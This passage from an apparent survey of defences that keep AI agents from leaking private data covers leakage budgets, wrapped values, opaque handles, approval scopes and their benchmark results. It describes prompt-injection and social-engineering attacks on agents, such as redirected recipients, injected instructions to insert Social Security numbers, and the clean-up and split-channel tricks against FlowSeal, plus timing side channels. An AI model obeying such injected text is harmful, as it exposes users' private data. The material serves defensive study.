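In the planted-code test, ADLER's answers never contained the code with a budget of 4 or 16 nats, but they contained it in 46 of 48 sessions with an unlimited budget. The theorem doesn't guarantee the result at 16 nats, because a six-digit code carries only 13.8 nats. Users had asked for the code but didn't get it at either budget, because ADLER sends the same answer to the user and the cloud. The local model working alone gave the correct code in 47 of 48 sessions and sent the cloud nothing.

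### The cost in accuracy

The main test used 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Yuan and colleagues replaced every number in the cloud model's copy with a placeholder. They tested local models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and a cloud model with 7 billion. The table shows the share of correct answers under lenient scoring, which accepts several answer formats.

| Method | 0.5B local model | 1.5B local model | Charge per answer |
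|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, numbers masked | 0.02 | 0.02 | None |
| ADLER, 16-nat budget | 0.02 | 0.04 | 16 nats |
| Local model alone | 0.41 | 0.67 | None |
| Program written by the cloud model | 0.69 | 0.69 | None |
| ADLER, unlimited budget | 0.83 | 0.85 | 72 and 52 nats |
| Cloud model with the full problem | 0.92 | 0.92 | Not applicable |

Without a limit, ADLER doubles the smaller model's accuracy but uploads almost everything. With a limit of 16 nats, it does far worse than the local model alone, so a user who wanted that limit would get better results without the cloud.

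A separate run with the smaller model tested more budgets under strict scoring, which accepts only the official answer format. Accuracy was 0.013 with 16 nats, 0.060 with 32, 0.490 with 64 and 0.753 without a limit. At each token, the client uses as much private evidence as the remaining budget allows. This probably explains the steep rise, because a small budget runs out early in the solution and the later steps have to proceed without the numbers. Without a limit, nine in ten answers used more than about 48 nats.

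The charge is an upper limit on the leak and can be much larger than the leak itself. Five two-digit numbers contain at most 22.5 nats of information, yet the average charge with the smaller model was 72 nats. Numbers accounted for only 30% of it. The rest came from other tokens, whose probabilities also shift when the local model reads the private text.

ADLER's results also depend on how it combines its two models. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) had earlier limited the divergence of a single model's output by averaging two distributions, one with the sensitive text and one without. When Yuan and colleagues applied this averaging to their two models without a budget, accuracy was 0.41, the same as the small local model alone, with 159 nats of leakage. Giving the private side full weight reproduces the local model. ADLER instead keeps the cloud model's reasoning and changes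 mainly the tokens that the private numbers affect.

### A program that leaks nothing

The program in the table divides the work more simply. The cloud model reads the masked problem and writes a function that takes the missing numbers as inputs. The client runs the function on the real numbers and shows the user the result. If the program has no network access and the client returns nothing to the cloud, the cloud receives nothing beyond the approved view. This approach needs one request, compared with ADLER's 52.

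ADLER beat the program by 14 percentage points with the smaller local model and 16 with the larger one. Yuan and colleagues recommend the program to users who can't accept how much of the leakage budget ADLER uses for this kind of arithmetic. Of 900 programs, 258 ran but gave a wrong answer and only 20 raised an error, so most failures came from faulty reasoning by the cloud model, which is small by cloud standards. A stronger cloud model might narrow ADLER's lead.

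The client must not report errors back, even though this would help fix the program. For example, a division-by-zero error could reveal one of the numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Ask Without Telling* that follow-up requests after a local failure can disclose details that the first request concealed.

### Questions about documents

A program can't replace the local model when the task is to find facts in private text. Yuan and colleagues tested this kind of task with questions that require combining facts from several passages, and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The answers were short, and two thirds used 16 nats or less of the leakage budget.

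On the MuSiQue questions, the cloud model scored 0.097 when it received only the question. ADLER with the smaller local model scored 0.157 with a 16-nat budget and 0.158 without a limit, so the budget kept almost all of the gain. But the same local model scored 0.150 alone, without sending anything to the cloud, and unlimited ADLER's score was not significantly different from that.

Collaboration can also make answers worse. On another set, 2WikiMQA, where the approved view included the passages that best matched the question, the cloud model scored 0.343 alone, while unlimited ADLER with the smaller local model scored 0.294. The view already contained much of the evidence, and adding the weaker model's reading of the document made the combined answer less accurate. ADLER beat both models working alone on a third set, HotpotQA, but this is weaker evidence because Yuan and colleagues had looked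 at those test questions during development.

### What the ledger doesn't cover

The ledger doesn't count the approved view, although that view can be revealing. In the maths test, the cloud received every word of each problem except the numbers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a health authority that asks a cloud model how to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even without names and quantities, the request suggests an emergency. Over 100 tasks, a cloud model's first guess at the purpose of such requests was right 93–99% of the time. Their own system rewrites the task as a different one with the same mathematical structure, such as dividing computer chips among jobs, which reduced correct guesses to nearly 0%. This result comes from tests with a guessing model and doesn't include a formal limit.

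ADLER therefore relies on the user to judge the view, and a later section examines how well people do this. The user has less control over the answer. The client sends each part to the cloud while the answer is still being written, so the user can't read the whole answer before deciding whether to release it. Once the user approves the view, only the budget limits what the answer reveals.

That limit also weakens with each answer about the same document, because the budgets add up. With 4 nats per answer, the limit on the chance of guessing a six-digit code rises from 34% after one answer to 63% after two and 89% after three. After four answers, the total is 16 nats and the budget no longer guarantees any protection. Yuan and colleagues therefore advise keeping one ledger per document, although their experiments set a new budget for each answer.

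Finally, the theorems cover the content of messages but not their timing. The client may take longer to process some private documents than others, and the cloud can measure the delay. Outsiders who can't decrypt the messages may also learn from the traffic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) used the size and timing of encrypted replies from 28 models to pick out conversations about money laundering. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) showed that patterns of accepted and rejected drafts can identify which of 50 known questions a user asked. Padding every packet to a fixed size reduced the accuracy of this second attack by 98%, but made the packets' contents 230 times larger.

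## TACIT and SecureClaw: using protected values without reading them

An agent can often move or transform data without knowing its content. For example, it can forward an invoice without reading the amount. TACIT and SecureClaw keep protected values away from the agent's main model and give the model stand-ins to work with. Data that never reaches the model can't leak through the model's messages, so declassification is needed less often. It is still needed when the model or an outside recipient has to learn something about the protected data.

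### The Classified wrapper in TACIT

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, in which an agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. A compiler checks each program before it runs. The design treats the cloud model that writes the programs as untrusted.

When a program reads a protected file, it receives the content inside a wrapper called Classified, which has three operations:

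- "map" applies a function to the content and puts the result in a new wrapper.
- "aggregate" combines two wrapped values into one wrapped pair.
- "reveal" returns the bare content, but only to code with a permission that the agent lacks.

The "reveal" operation is the declassification step. The library interface that Odersky and colleagues publish for agents leaves it out altogether.

Any function passed to "map" must be pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't write to a file, contact a website or cause any other outside effect. The compiler enforces this by tracking capabilities, which are program values that grant access to something, such as an open file. Every function's type lists the capabilities it uses, and a pure function's list is empty.

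Suppose "secret" is a wrapped piece of text and "f" is an ordinary file. The compiler accepts this line, which trims the text and converts it to capitals:

`secret.map(_.trim.toUpperCase)`

The function uses no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. The compiler rejects a line that also writes the text to the file:

`secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })`

This function has the type `String ->{f} String`, which records its use of `f`, but `map` requires a function with no capabilities, so the program never runs. The agent can't get around this by opening a new file or network connection inside the function, because that also requires a capability.

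An error can leak information just as a refusal can, so TACIT's version for the AgentDojo benchmark hides errors that occur inside "map" from the agent. The agent then can't tell that its code has failed, and the user may get an empty result.

### How the user gets an answer

Summarizing a contract requires a language model, so TACIT provides a second one that runs locally and may read secrets. It takes wrapped text and returns a wrapped answer. It has no tools. It must also retain nothing from one request to the next, but the compiler can't check this requirement.

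Printed output goes to two channels. If Alex asks for a summary of a classified contract, the program passes the contract to the local model and prints the result. Alex's terminal shows the summary, while the cloud model receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)". If Alex then asks how long the summary is, the agent writes code to measure it. Alex sees the number, while the agent again receives only the redaction. No outsider has learned anything, so nothing counts against a leakage budget.

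However, the agent can't adapt its actions to the content. Suppose Alex wants it to email a lawyer only if the contract contains a penalty clause. Sending the email would reveal that the clause exists, so this task needs a release even if the email is blank.

### TACIT's safety test

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords for online services. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user made the malicious request, for example by posing as an administrator who needed the passwords. They ran all 131 trials with and without the wrapper and checked whether any secret appeared in the agent's output.

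| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No leak, with wrapper | 131 of 131 | 131 of 131 |
| No leak, without wrapper | 129 of 131 (98.5%) | 120 of 131 (91.6%) |
| Injection trials only, without wrapper | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| Malicious requests only, without wrapper | 9 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Task success, with wrapper | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Task success, without wrapper | 83.3% | 88.3% |

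The overall rates make the unprotected models look safer than they were against malicious requests, because most trials used injections that both models usually resisted. The task success rates cover only the 120 injection trials. Claude scored lower without the wrapper, but it often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. Odersky and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their setup, so it isn't good evidence that wrapping helps Claude complete tasks.

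The compiler's check is a stronger reason for confidence than 131 clean trials, since it applies to every program the agent submits. But Odersky and colleagues acknowledge several gaps:

- **Timing.** Code inside "map" can run for longer when a secret has a certain value, which reveals a bit to anyone who measures the delay. Repeated runs would add up, as in the CaMeL example.
- **External commands.** The compiler can't check what another program does once the agent starts it. The only protection left is the list of permitted commands, plus any sandbox around them.
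- **Trusted code.** The guarantee depends on the compiler, the local model and about 1,000 lines of reusable library code. Programmers can exempt library modules from the restrictions after verifying them by hand. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but the restricted version of Scala for agents doesn't yet have a complete one.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, where one attack counted as successful across two models. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review containing the attacker's recommendation. With o4-mini-high, TACIT's task completion rate was 3 to 29 percentage points below CaMeL's published results in all four areas. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was higher in two areas and lower in two.

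The AgentDojo version seems to enforce purity less strictly. According to the agent's instructions, side effects inside "map" happen immediately, and the functions for sending money or email don't list any capabilities. The low attack rate is therefore better evidence of resistance to prompt injection than of secrecy.

On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher when they wrote Scala than when they used ordinary tool calls. However, the tools in that test return customer data unwrapped, so the result doesn't show how hiding the data would affect scores.

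### Opaque handles in SecureClaw

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, replace protected values with opaque handles. A handle is a random reference that the agent can pass around but can't turn back into the value. Their example is an agent that sends an invoice to an approver:

1. A trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent the handle INV_42 with a short summary, "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday."
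2. The agent plans with the summary and proposes sending INV_42 to the approver's address.
3. A policy engine checks the complete request, including the recipient.
4. A trusted executor confirms that the request hasn't changed, replaces the handle with the invoice and sends it.

A handle is neither a hash nor an encrypted copy of the value, which matters for data that is easy to guess. If the gateway used a plain hash of a date of birth, an attacker could hash all 36,500 possible dates and look for a match. Each handle also has an expiry time and a list of permitted destinations, so it is useless to an outsider who receives it.

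*SlotGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Its references show the type of the hidden value, so the model can tell a file path from a password. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026) adds that software must hide the values again in each tool's results, because the results can contain an identifier that the request concealed.

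Handles keep content confidential, but they don't make it trustworthy. If the approver's agent opens the invoice, instructions planted in it can steer that agent. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* therefore records the content's origin and treats it as untrusted again when another agent reads it.

### What a summary reveals

A handle alone gives the model too little information for many tasks, so SecureClaw's summaries declassify part of the data. Fixed code writes them without a language model. It keeps at most eight items from each list and eight fields from each record, and cuts each text field to 512 characters. It also replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens and removes some suspicious markers.

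A summary has no total length limit. Even a single text field of 512 one-byte characters can carry up to 4,096 bits under the output-counting rule, so these limits are far looser than the leakage budgets discussed earlier.

Ma and Schmid measured the summaries with 122 pairs of inputs. The inputs in each pair differed in one sensitive place, and the test checked whether their summaries differed too. Changes to standard email addresses, account numbers or web addresses never showed, and neither did text beyond the length limits. But the summaries differed in all 35 pairs where the change was in one of these places:

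- the first 512 characters of free text
- a subject line
- one of the first eight items in a list
- a plain-text name in a bank transaction
- a malformed identifier that the code didn't recognize.

These 35 pairs are 29% of the total, but that share depends on the mix of test cases, so it doesn't predict how often real summaries leak. A diagnosis in the first line of an email would reach the model in full. A date of birth probably would too, unless the system's rules specifically hide it.

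The gateway can also miss a protected field. When Ma and Schmid made it miss 1% of protected fields at random, protected values leaked in 3.6% of attacked sessions. At 10%, they leaked in 13.1%. An automatic detector found 99.2% of the protected fields, but it found all of them in only 879 of 996 tasks. Hiding too much did less harm, since a cautious rule based on the data's format leaked no protected values in the same 996 tasks and the agent still completed 85.9% of them.

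### SecureClaw's security and task success

Ma and Schmid ran their main comparison on GPT-4o-mini, using the benchmarks AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and AgentLeak. Agent Security Bench tests whether injected text can trigger harmful actions, and AgentLeak checks for private data in final answers, messages between agents and shared memory.

| Measure | No defence | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 31.5% | 0.6% |
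| AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | 47.2% | 56.6% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without attack | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Agent Security Bench, successful attacks | 91.7% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, tasks completed | 0.9% | 88.9% |
| AgentLeak, attacked sessions with a leak | 94.0% | 3.2% |

SecureClaw completed more tasks under attack because the attacks no longer diverted the agent. Without an attack, it lowered task completion on AgentDojo by about 9 percentage points. CaMeL stopped every attack in an adapted version of the same test but completed only 29.9% of tasks without an attack.

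The result on Agent Security Bench doesn't seem to depend on the use of GPT-4o-mini, an old model. No attack succeeded on that benchmark with any of five models, including the newer GPT-5.6-Luna.

In a smaller test with 24 attacked sessions, removing the handles caused leaks between agents in five sessions and leaks into shared memory in two. Removing the executor's checks while keeping the handles caused neither kind of leak. The handles therefore keep the values secret, and the executor prevents unauthorized actions.

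Four attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, all through actions the policy allowed. In three, the attacker chose the action's target. A handle can't prevent this, because the executor will deliver the real value to any recipient the policy accepts.

On AgentLeak, 15 of the 16 leaks were in final answers. The test software automatically confirmed the release of these answers, and Ma and Schmid didn't run a matching test without confirmation. The results therefore don't show which answers a real user would have stopped. No request needed confirmation in the main runs of the other two benchmarks.

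### Choosing a sufficient message from a list

An agent that must tell an outsider something can choose what to say from a prepared list. Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), the system by Xu and colleagues whose budget results appeared earlier, works this way. In their example, one agent has a user's calendar and the reason for each absence, while a coordinating agent needs only a possible meeting time.

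The list might contain a full explanation, a redacted summary and a single time slot. MNC first discards any message that contains forbidden fields or is insufficient for the task. It then sends the time slot, which has the lowest estimated risk of the remaining messages. A redacted summary can still be risky, because a gap every Tuesday morning may suggest medical treatment even without the word "medical".

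Each message has a contract that sets its purpose, recipient, permitted fields and reuse rules. For the meeting, the time slot is valid for one turn, and the coordinator may not forward it or save it to memory. Any message derived from it must have the same limits or stricter ones.

In the main comparison, which used three small models, unrestricted sharing raised an adversary's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points, while MNC without its budget raised it by 3.5. A simpler system that always sent a short, fixed result did equally well, so most of the initial privacy gain comes from replacing free text with short, prepared messages.

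"Minimum" here means the best option on the developer's list, and sometimes no option is both safe and sufficient. MNC can then give the private calculation to a trusted broker, decline to answer or ask the user. Xu and colleagues tested this on 400 tasks, some of which had no safe prepared message:

| System | Tasks completed | Cases exposing forbidden data |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sharing | 86.5% | 58.4% |
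| MNC without budget or broker | 68.4% | 4.2% |
| MNC with budget and broker | 80.4% | 1.6% |

The broker handled 41.6% of these tasks. In the main comparison, however, adding it to the budgeted version reduced task completion from 47.3% to 37.8%. The agents often failed to fit the broker's result into their plans.

### Which tasks still need a release

These designs separate what the agent's model needs from what the recipient needs.

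| Task | What the agent's model must see | What an outsider must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a contract for Alex | Nothing from the contract | Nothing |
| Forward an invoice to an approver | A handle and perhaps a summary | Nothing, if the approver may already read it |
| Arrange a meeting | One possible time | The same time |
| Email a lawyer if a contract has a penalty clause | Nothing, if trusted code checks for the clause | That the clause exists |
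| Give a clinic a date of birth | A handle | The full date |

A clinic that needs a date of birth to find a patient's record can't use a handle. SecureClaw's executor could insert the date into the clinic's form at the last moment, so the date would never reach the agent's model. The clinic would still learn the full date, and the release would use as much of a leakage budget as if the model had entered it.

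TACIT's published interface cannot send a wrapped date to the clinic, because its functions for web requests accept only plain text. A developer would have to add a trusted function to do this, and that function would be the declassifier. Odersky and colleagues suggest putting declassification checks in the library but leave them to future work.

The system also has to decide whether the clinic should get the date. *ArguShield* (2026) bases such decisions on where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient is appropriate. A home address in a user's profile, for instance, shouldn't go into a hotel booking just because the form has a field for it. ArguShield can release a value silently, ask for confirmation or block it for that recipient. It never releases a value silently when the evidence is ambiguous. If it asks Alex to confirm, trusted code has to show him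 the actual date, because he can't judge a request to send "DOB_7" to a clinic.

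## Agent libOS, APPA and GAAP: what one approval covers

When Alex confirms that his agent may send his date of birth to a clinic, the system has to decide what else his answer permits. A one-shot release covers one message and then expires, whereas a standing permission is stored and applied to later releases of the same kind. One-shot releases leave an attacker little to reuse, but Alex has to confirm again for every form. If he grants a standing permission, he answers only once, but the agent can keep sending his date of birth long after he has forgotten that he approved it.

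Three systems from 2026 differ in what one approval covers. Agent libOS requires a one-shot release for sensitive data. APPA limits each approval to one tool call but lets a rule or a model grant it. GAAP stores the user's answers. None of the three limits how much recipients learn in total.

### What a one-shot release binds in Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that work for long periods and can load new skills, write their own tools and start other agents. Because an agent's tools keep changing, the runtime doesn't treat access to a tool as permission to use it. The runtime first checks whether the agent may perform the action, which can require a person's approval. It then checks separately whether the data may go to the recipient.

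For the second check, the runtime looks up the recipient in a registry that the model can't edit. Each entry states how far to trust a recipient and how sensitive the data it receives may be. For some recipients, sensitive data also needs a one-shot release from a person. The release specifies:

- the agent process and the operation
- the recipient, its trust level and the current version of the registry
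- the exact payload, identified by a hash
- the versions of the files and stored objects the payload came from
- the labels on the data
- the limits set for the task
- the state of the target, where this matters
- a deadline.

The agent can't pass the release on to another agent. The release also leaves the labels unchanged, so the date of birth stays just as confidential after Alex's approval, and the next message needs its own release. Permanently lowering a label requires a separate administrative permission, and the model's memory tools provide no way to request it.

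A release can't make untrusted data trusted either. Some actions require data of a minimum integrity, and Alex can't waive this requirement by approving the message. Agent libOS is stricter here than the endorsement described by Myers and colleagues, which lets a person vouch for untrusted data by confirming it.

### From approval to delivery

After Alex approves the clinic's form, the runtime handles it as follows:

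1. It puts the request into a standard form and identifies the recipient and the source data.
2. In one database transaction, it reserves the release and records what it is about to send. Nothing has left the machine yet.
3. Immediately before sending, it checks again that the permissions, the recipient and the sources are still the same.
4. It sends the form.
5. It records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, and uses up the release. If it can establish that sending never began, it restores the release instead.

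Suppose that after Alex approves the form, injected text gets the agent to replace the clinic's address with an attacker's. The release names the clinic, so it doesn't cover the new address. If the registry has no entry for that address, the runtime treats it as untrusted by default and refuses to send it sensitive data, without asking Alex. Changing one digit on the form would also invalidate the release, because the hash would no longer match. An update to the file that supplied the date would invalidate it too.

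If the clinic's server accepts the form but the connection drops before its reply arrives, the runtime can't tell whether the clinic has the form. It records the outcome as unknown, uses up the release and doesn't send the form again, even after a restart. If the connection to the clinic supports it, the runtime can look for a receipt. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and sending the form again requires a new release.

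If a release stayed valid after an unknown outcome, anyone able to block replies could turn one approval into many deliveries. A second copy of the same form would tell the clinic almost nothing new, so this rule matters more for payments and orders than for confidentiality. The drawback is that Alex may have to approve a form again if it never arrived.

Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks without a language model, and none of the agent's 119 actions were unauthorized. With a simple wrapper that asked for confirmation around each tool, 20 of 64 actions were unauthorized. However, there were also no unauthorized actions when Agent libOS's own approval check was removed, so these tasks don't show how much the approvals contribute. The runtime also passed six tests that interrupted it at different points and allowed it to send a request at most once. In twelve further runs with a real model, the agent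 stayed within the rules and completed its tasks. Zhang doesn't report how many questions a user would have to answer.

### Call-scoped authority in APPA

In Agent libOS, a person approves each sensitive release. When a tool call fails a label check, *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) can refer it to an authority, which may be a fixed rule, a person or a second language model. The authority judges the rendered call, meaning the call with every argument filled in.

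Each authority has a mandate, declared in advance, that limits what it may approve. For example, a manager's mandate might cover emails to business partners but not posts on a public website. In a single step, APPA renders the call, collects the required approvals, logs them and dispatches the call. The approvals exist only within that step, so the agent can't save one for later.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an approval never extends to another call. They also prove that an attacker who controls everything the model reads can't obtain an exception outside the declared mandates. The attacker can still benefit if an authority makes a bad decision within its mandate, so giving an unreliable authority a broad mandate weakens the protection considerably.

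In one APPA example, a support agent reads a customer's ticket that only internal staff may see. After that, the agent can no longer post a public issue on GitHub, and an email to someone outside the company fails the label check. APPA responds with a list of permitted ways to proceed. The agent can request approval for that one email, but the agent's label stays the same, so a second email to the same person would need another approval.

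It could also have avoided the problem by starting a temporary branch to read the ticket. The branch returns only fields that the main agent specified in advance, such as a severity level, and APPA discards everything else the branch read. The main agent can keep its less restrictive label if the policy permits this for those fields. Such a policy is a form of declassification, because even a severity level reveals something about the ticket.

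A tool call can be fully specified without showing the text it will send. One of APPA's test tools reads a legal file and emails it in the same call. APPA takes the file's label into account before the tool runs, which prevents the call from passing a check made too early. But the rendered call contains the file's name and the recipient, not the text, so a person asked to approve it would also need to see the file. Agent libOS binds a release to the versions of its sources, so a later edit to the file would invalidate the approval.

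### APPA's evaluation

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 security tasks, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office tasks. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Half the runs used ordinary instructions, and the other half used instructions that encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow instructions embedded in documents. The table combines results from all three models and both sets of instructions.

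| | AgentThreatBench | Bench-Corp |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with APPA | 720 | 600 |
| Tasks completed without enforcement | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Tasks completed with APPA | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| Successful attacks without enforcement | 32.6% | 32.8% |
| Successful attacks with APPA | 0% | 0% |

APPA stopped every attack, but it reduced task completion by very different amounts on the benchmarks. The result is better on Bench-Corp, which Kravchenko and colleagues designed to exercise APPA's own mechanisms. The drop of 19 percentage points on AgentThreatBench is partly a scoring problem, because some correct answers lacked the exact phrase the scorer required. The 1,320 runs repeat 44 task designs, so they are not independent tests.

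In another test on Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna, the complete system finished 88.0% of tasks. It finished 56.5% without temporary branches, and 35.0% when the agent couldn't act on APPA's suggested ways to proceed. No attack succeeded in any version. Blocking alone was enough for security in these tests, and the recovery options let the agent finish more tasks. No version removed only the approvals, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

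APPA also did better on Bench-Corp than two configurations of FIDES, the information-flow system by Costa and colleagues. Those configurations completed about 41% of tasks and let about 31% of attacks succeed. Kravchenko and colleagues set up both, and the policies they gave FIDES couldn't express several of the benchmark's rules, such as a requirement to send something exactly once. The results therefore depend on the policies as much as on the systems.

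Kravchenko and colleagues don't report how many calls needed an approval or how many would have gone to a person. They leave approval fatigue to future work.

### When a model approves the release

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* has the most detailed test of a model as an approver. Its system, FlowSeal, allows messages to trusted recipients, blocks messages to blacklisted ones and leaves the rest to the content checker mentioned in the first section. The checker is a language model that receives the protected records the agent has read and the text the agent proposes to send. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED, without an explanation.

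The checker doesn't see the conversation that led to the message. This matters because the attacks in the paper work by disguising a request for private data as ordinary work. In the main example, Jane's agent holds a mental health diagnosis belonging to Mark, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. She can try three approaches:

- **Shared work.** Emily creates a shared page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, and the agent fills it in.
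- **Clean-up.** Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the incorrect ones. The remaining statements are the true ones.
- **Split channels.** An email tells the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times. The comparison system relies on a detailed prompt instructing the agent to verify identities and obtain consent.

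| Attack | Consent rules in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean-up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Across all eight attacks in the paper, FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3% of items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the consent rules.

A checker's input seems to matter as much as the fact that the checker is a model. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack obtained 34.7% of the private facts despite PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a model judges the agent's whole sequence of actions. FlowSeal leaked nothing in the same test. PrivacyChecker's model read the attacker's page and adopted the page's description of the task, and the model's verdicts were only advisory.

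FlowSeal's usefulness also depends on the checker. When the researchers replaced the checker with code that always returned BLOCKED, the shared-work attack obtained 1.3% of items, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. With code that always returned SAFE, the agent completed 79.4% of harmless tasks, and the attack obtained 24.9% of items.

If the checker wrongly answers SAFE, the message goes out and no later check can stop it. FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem excludes this case. The paper identifies paraphrases as the main cause of errors and warns that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. Retries increase the risk because an agent can reword a blocked message and submit it again. If the checker had a 2% chance of missing each new version, independently of the others, ten attempts would give about an 18% chance that at least one got through.

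The paper's threat model excludes prompt injection, so its results don't show how the checker would respond to a proposed message containing text addressed to the checker.

A wrong BLOCKED answer discloses nothing but can stop legitimate work. When the data's owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of the requested disclosures, while four prompt-based defences completed 61.0% to 85.6%. The paper attributes the lower rate to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often. But the agent still asked 0.71 times per run on average, so other obstacles probably contributed.

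The three designs give a model very different amounts of power. FlowSeal's checker can release any protected record to a recipient that isn't on the blacklist. In APPA, a model's mandate limits which exceptions it can grant. Agent libOS has an optional classifier, off by default, that can send a request to a person. The classifier can also help approve requests, but only for a fixed list of low-risk read and comparison operations, and only after every other check has passed.

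### Standing permissions in GAAP

Stanley and colleagues' GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) stores a yes or no for each pair of a private data item and a recipient, rather than limiting an approval to one release.

GAAP keeps private data in a database under names such as "date of birth". The model sees the names but not the values. To carry out a task, the model writes a Python program that refers to the data by name, and GAAP analyses the program to find which items could reach each outside service. Before the program contacts a service, GAAP looks for a saved answer from the user for each of those items. If an answer is missing, GAAP asks the user and saves the reply. The user can also allow a release "just once" or revoke a permission later.

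There are no default permissions, because people have different data, contacts and preferences. New users therefore get many questions at first.

GAAP uses annotations that describe each tool's recipients to make its permission prompts clear. With them, a prompt can cover sharing one file with one email address. Without them, it might cover sharing all of the user's files with everyone reachable through an email service. GAAP treats the annotations as correct, so a mistake in one can make a permission cover the wrong recipient. Stanley and colleagues suggest that an open-source community could write and check the annotations.

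### Tracking data across tasks

An agent can send data out in one task and get it back in another. Suppose an agent gives an airline a passport number during check-in. A week later, Alex asks the agent to download the booking confirmation and email it to a colleague. The confirmation may contain the passport number, although the agent never looked it up during the second task.

GAAP handles this with a disclosure log, which records each item sent, the recipient, the time and the content of the call. When the airline's reply arrives, GAAP treats it as possibly containing anything the airline has already received. GAAP therefore checks whether the colleague is allowed to receive the passport number before the agent forwards the confirmation. An annotation can narrow what a reply is treated as containing, for instance by specifying that a service never returns passwords.

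Without such annotations, the log can cause label creep across tasks. Each new item sent to a service adds to the labels on all of that service's later replies, so the agent needs more permissions to pass those replies on. The log also omits anything the user gave the airline directly. In that case, GAAP still labels the reply as coming from the airline, but its question to the user is less specific.

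### The AI provider as a recipient

GAAP also treats the company that runs the model as an outside recipient. Many tasks don't require disclosing data to that company. For example, the program can copy a date of birth from the database to a clinic's form without passing it to the model.

Sometimes the model has to read private data before it can continue. In one test task, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a text file. The first program reads the file, and GAAP asks the user whether it may send the contents to the model provider. If the user agrees, the model reads them and writes a second program. GAAP keeps track of the file's contents when it checks that program and any later ones.

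GAAP doesn't protect private details typed into a request, because the provider always receives the request itself. Users therefore have to refer to their data by name, asking "Given my age, am I eligible to vote?" instead of stating their age. The provider can also see when the user makes each request.

### GAAP's tests and the number of questions

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5 on 20 tasks and three prompt injections. The first tells the agent to add the user's Social Security number to every tool call, the second to put a phone number in every email, and the third to use the Social Security number wherever a task needs the phone number. They compared GAAP with an unprotected agent, a model that judged each call after reading the agent's full context, and Conseca, in which an isolated model writes a policy for the tool calls.

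| | Unprotected | Model as judge | Conseca | GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number added to calls | 75% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Phone number added to emails | 100% | Some | Some | 0% |
| Social Security number sent as phone number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, own set | 81.0% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo | 80.1% | 69.8% | 45.3% | 64.6% |

The first three rows show how often each attack succeeded on the tasks where it was possible. The third attack applied to only two of the 20 tasks, but it shows an advantage of tracking data by origin. A Social Security number in a phone number field looked acceptable to both model-based defences, while GAAP still recognised it because it had tracked the value from the database. GAAP then asks the user, and the number stays private only if the user refuses.

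GAAP's task completion rate was 5 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's on GAAP's own task set and 15.5 points lower on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, GAAP matched CaMeL when CaMeL had one attempt to write its program. With up to ten attempts, CaMeL completed 71.0% of tasks.

To measure the value of stored permissions, Stanley and colleagues ran the 20 tasks in sequence, with and without clearing the permissions after each task.

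| | Permissions cleared after each task | Permissions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions requested | 85 | 55 |
| Times the user had to respond | 58 | 39 |

The second row is lower because GAAP combines requests that arise together. Keeping permissions reduced the interruptions by a third, to 39 for 20 tasks, which is still about two per task. Conseca averaged five questions for the whole set. GAAP's number should fall further for someone who keeps using the same services, but the test was too short to show how far.

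GAAP took 13% longer than the unprotected agent on average. Its model charges for the whole set were $0.52, compared with $0.67 for the unprotected agent, because it sent less text to the model.

### Fewer questions or narrower approvals

Suppose Alex has approved a form that gives the clinic his date of birth, and didn't choose "just once" in GAAP. The table shows what each system would do with later requests, assuming each piece of data is sensitive enough to need approval.

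| Later request | Agent libOS | APPA | GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the same form again | Needs a new release | Needs a new approval | Sends it |
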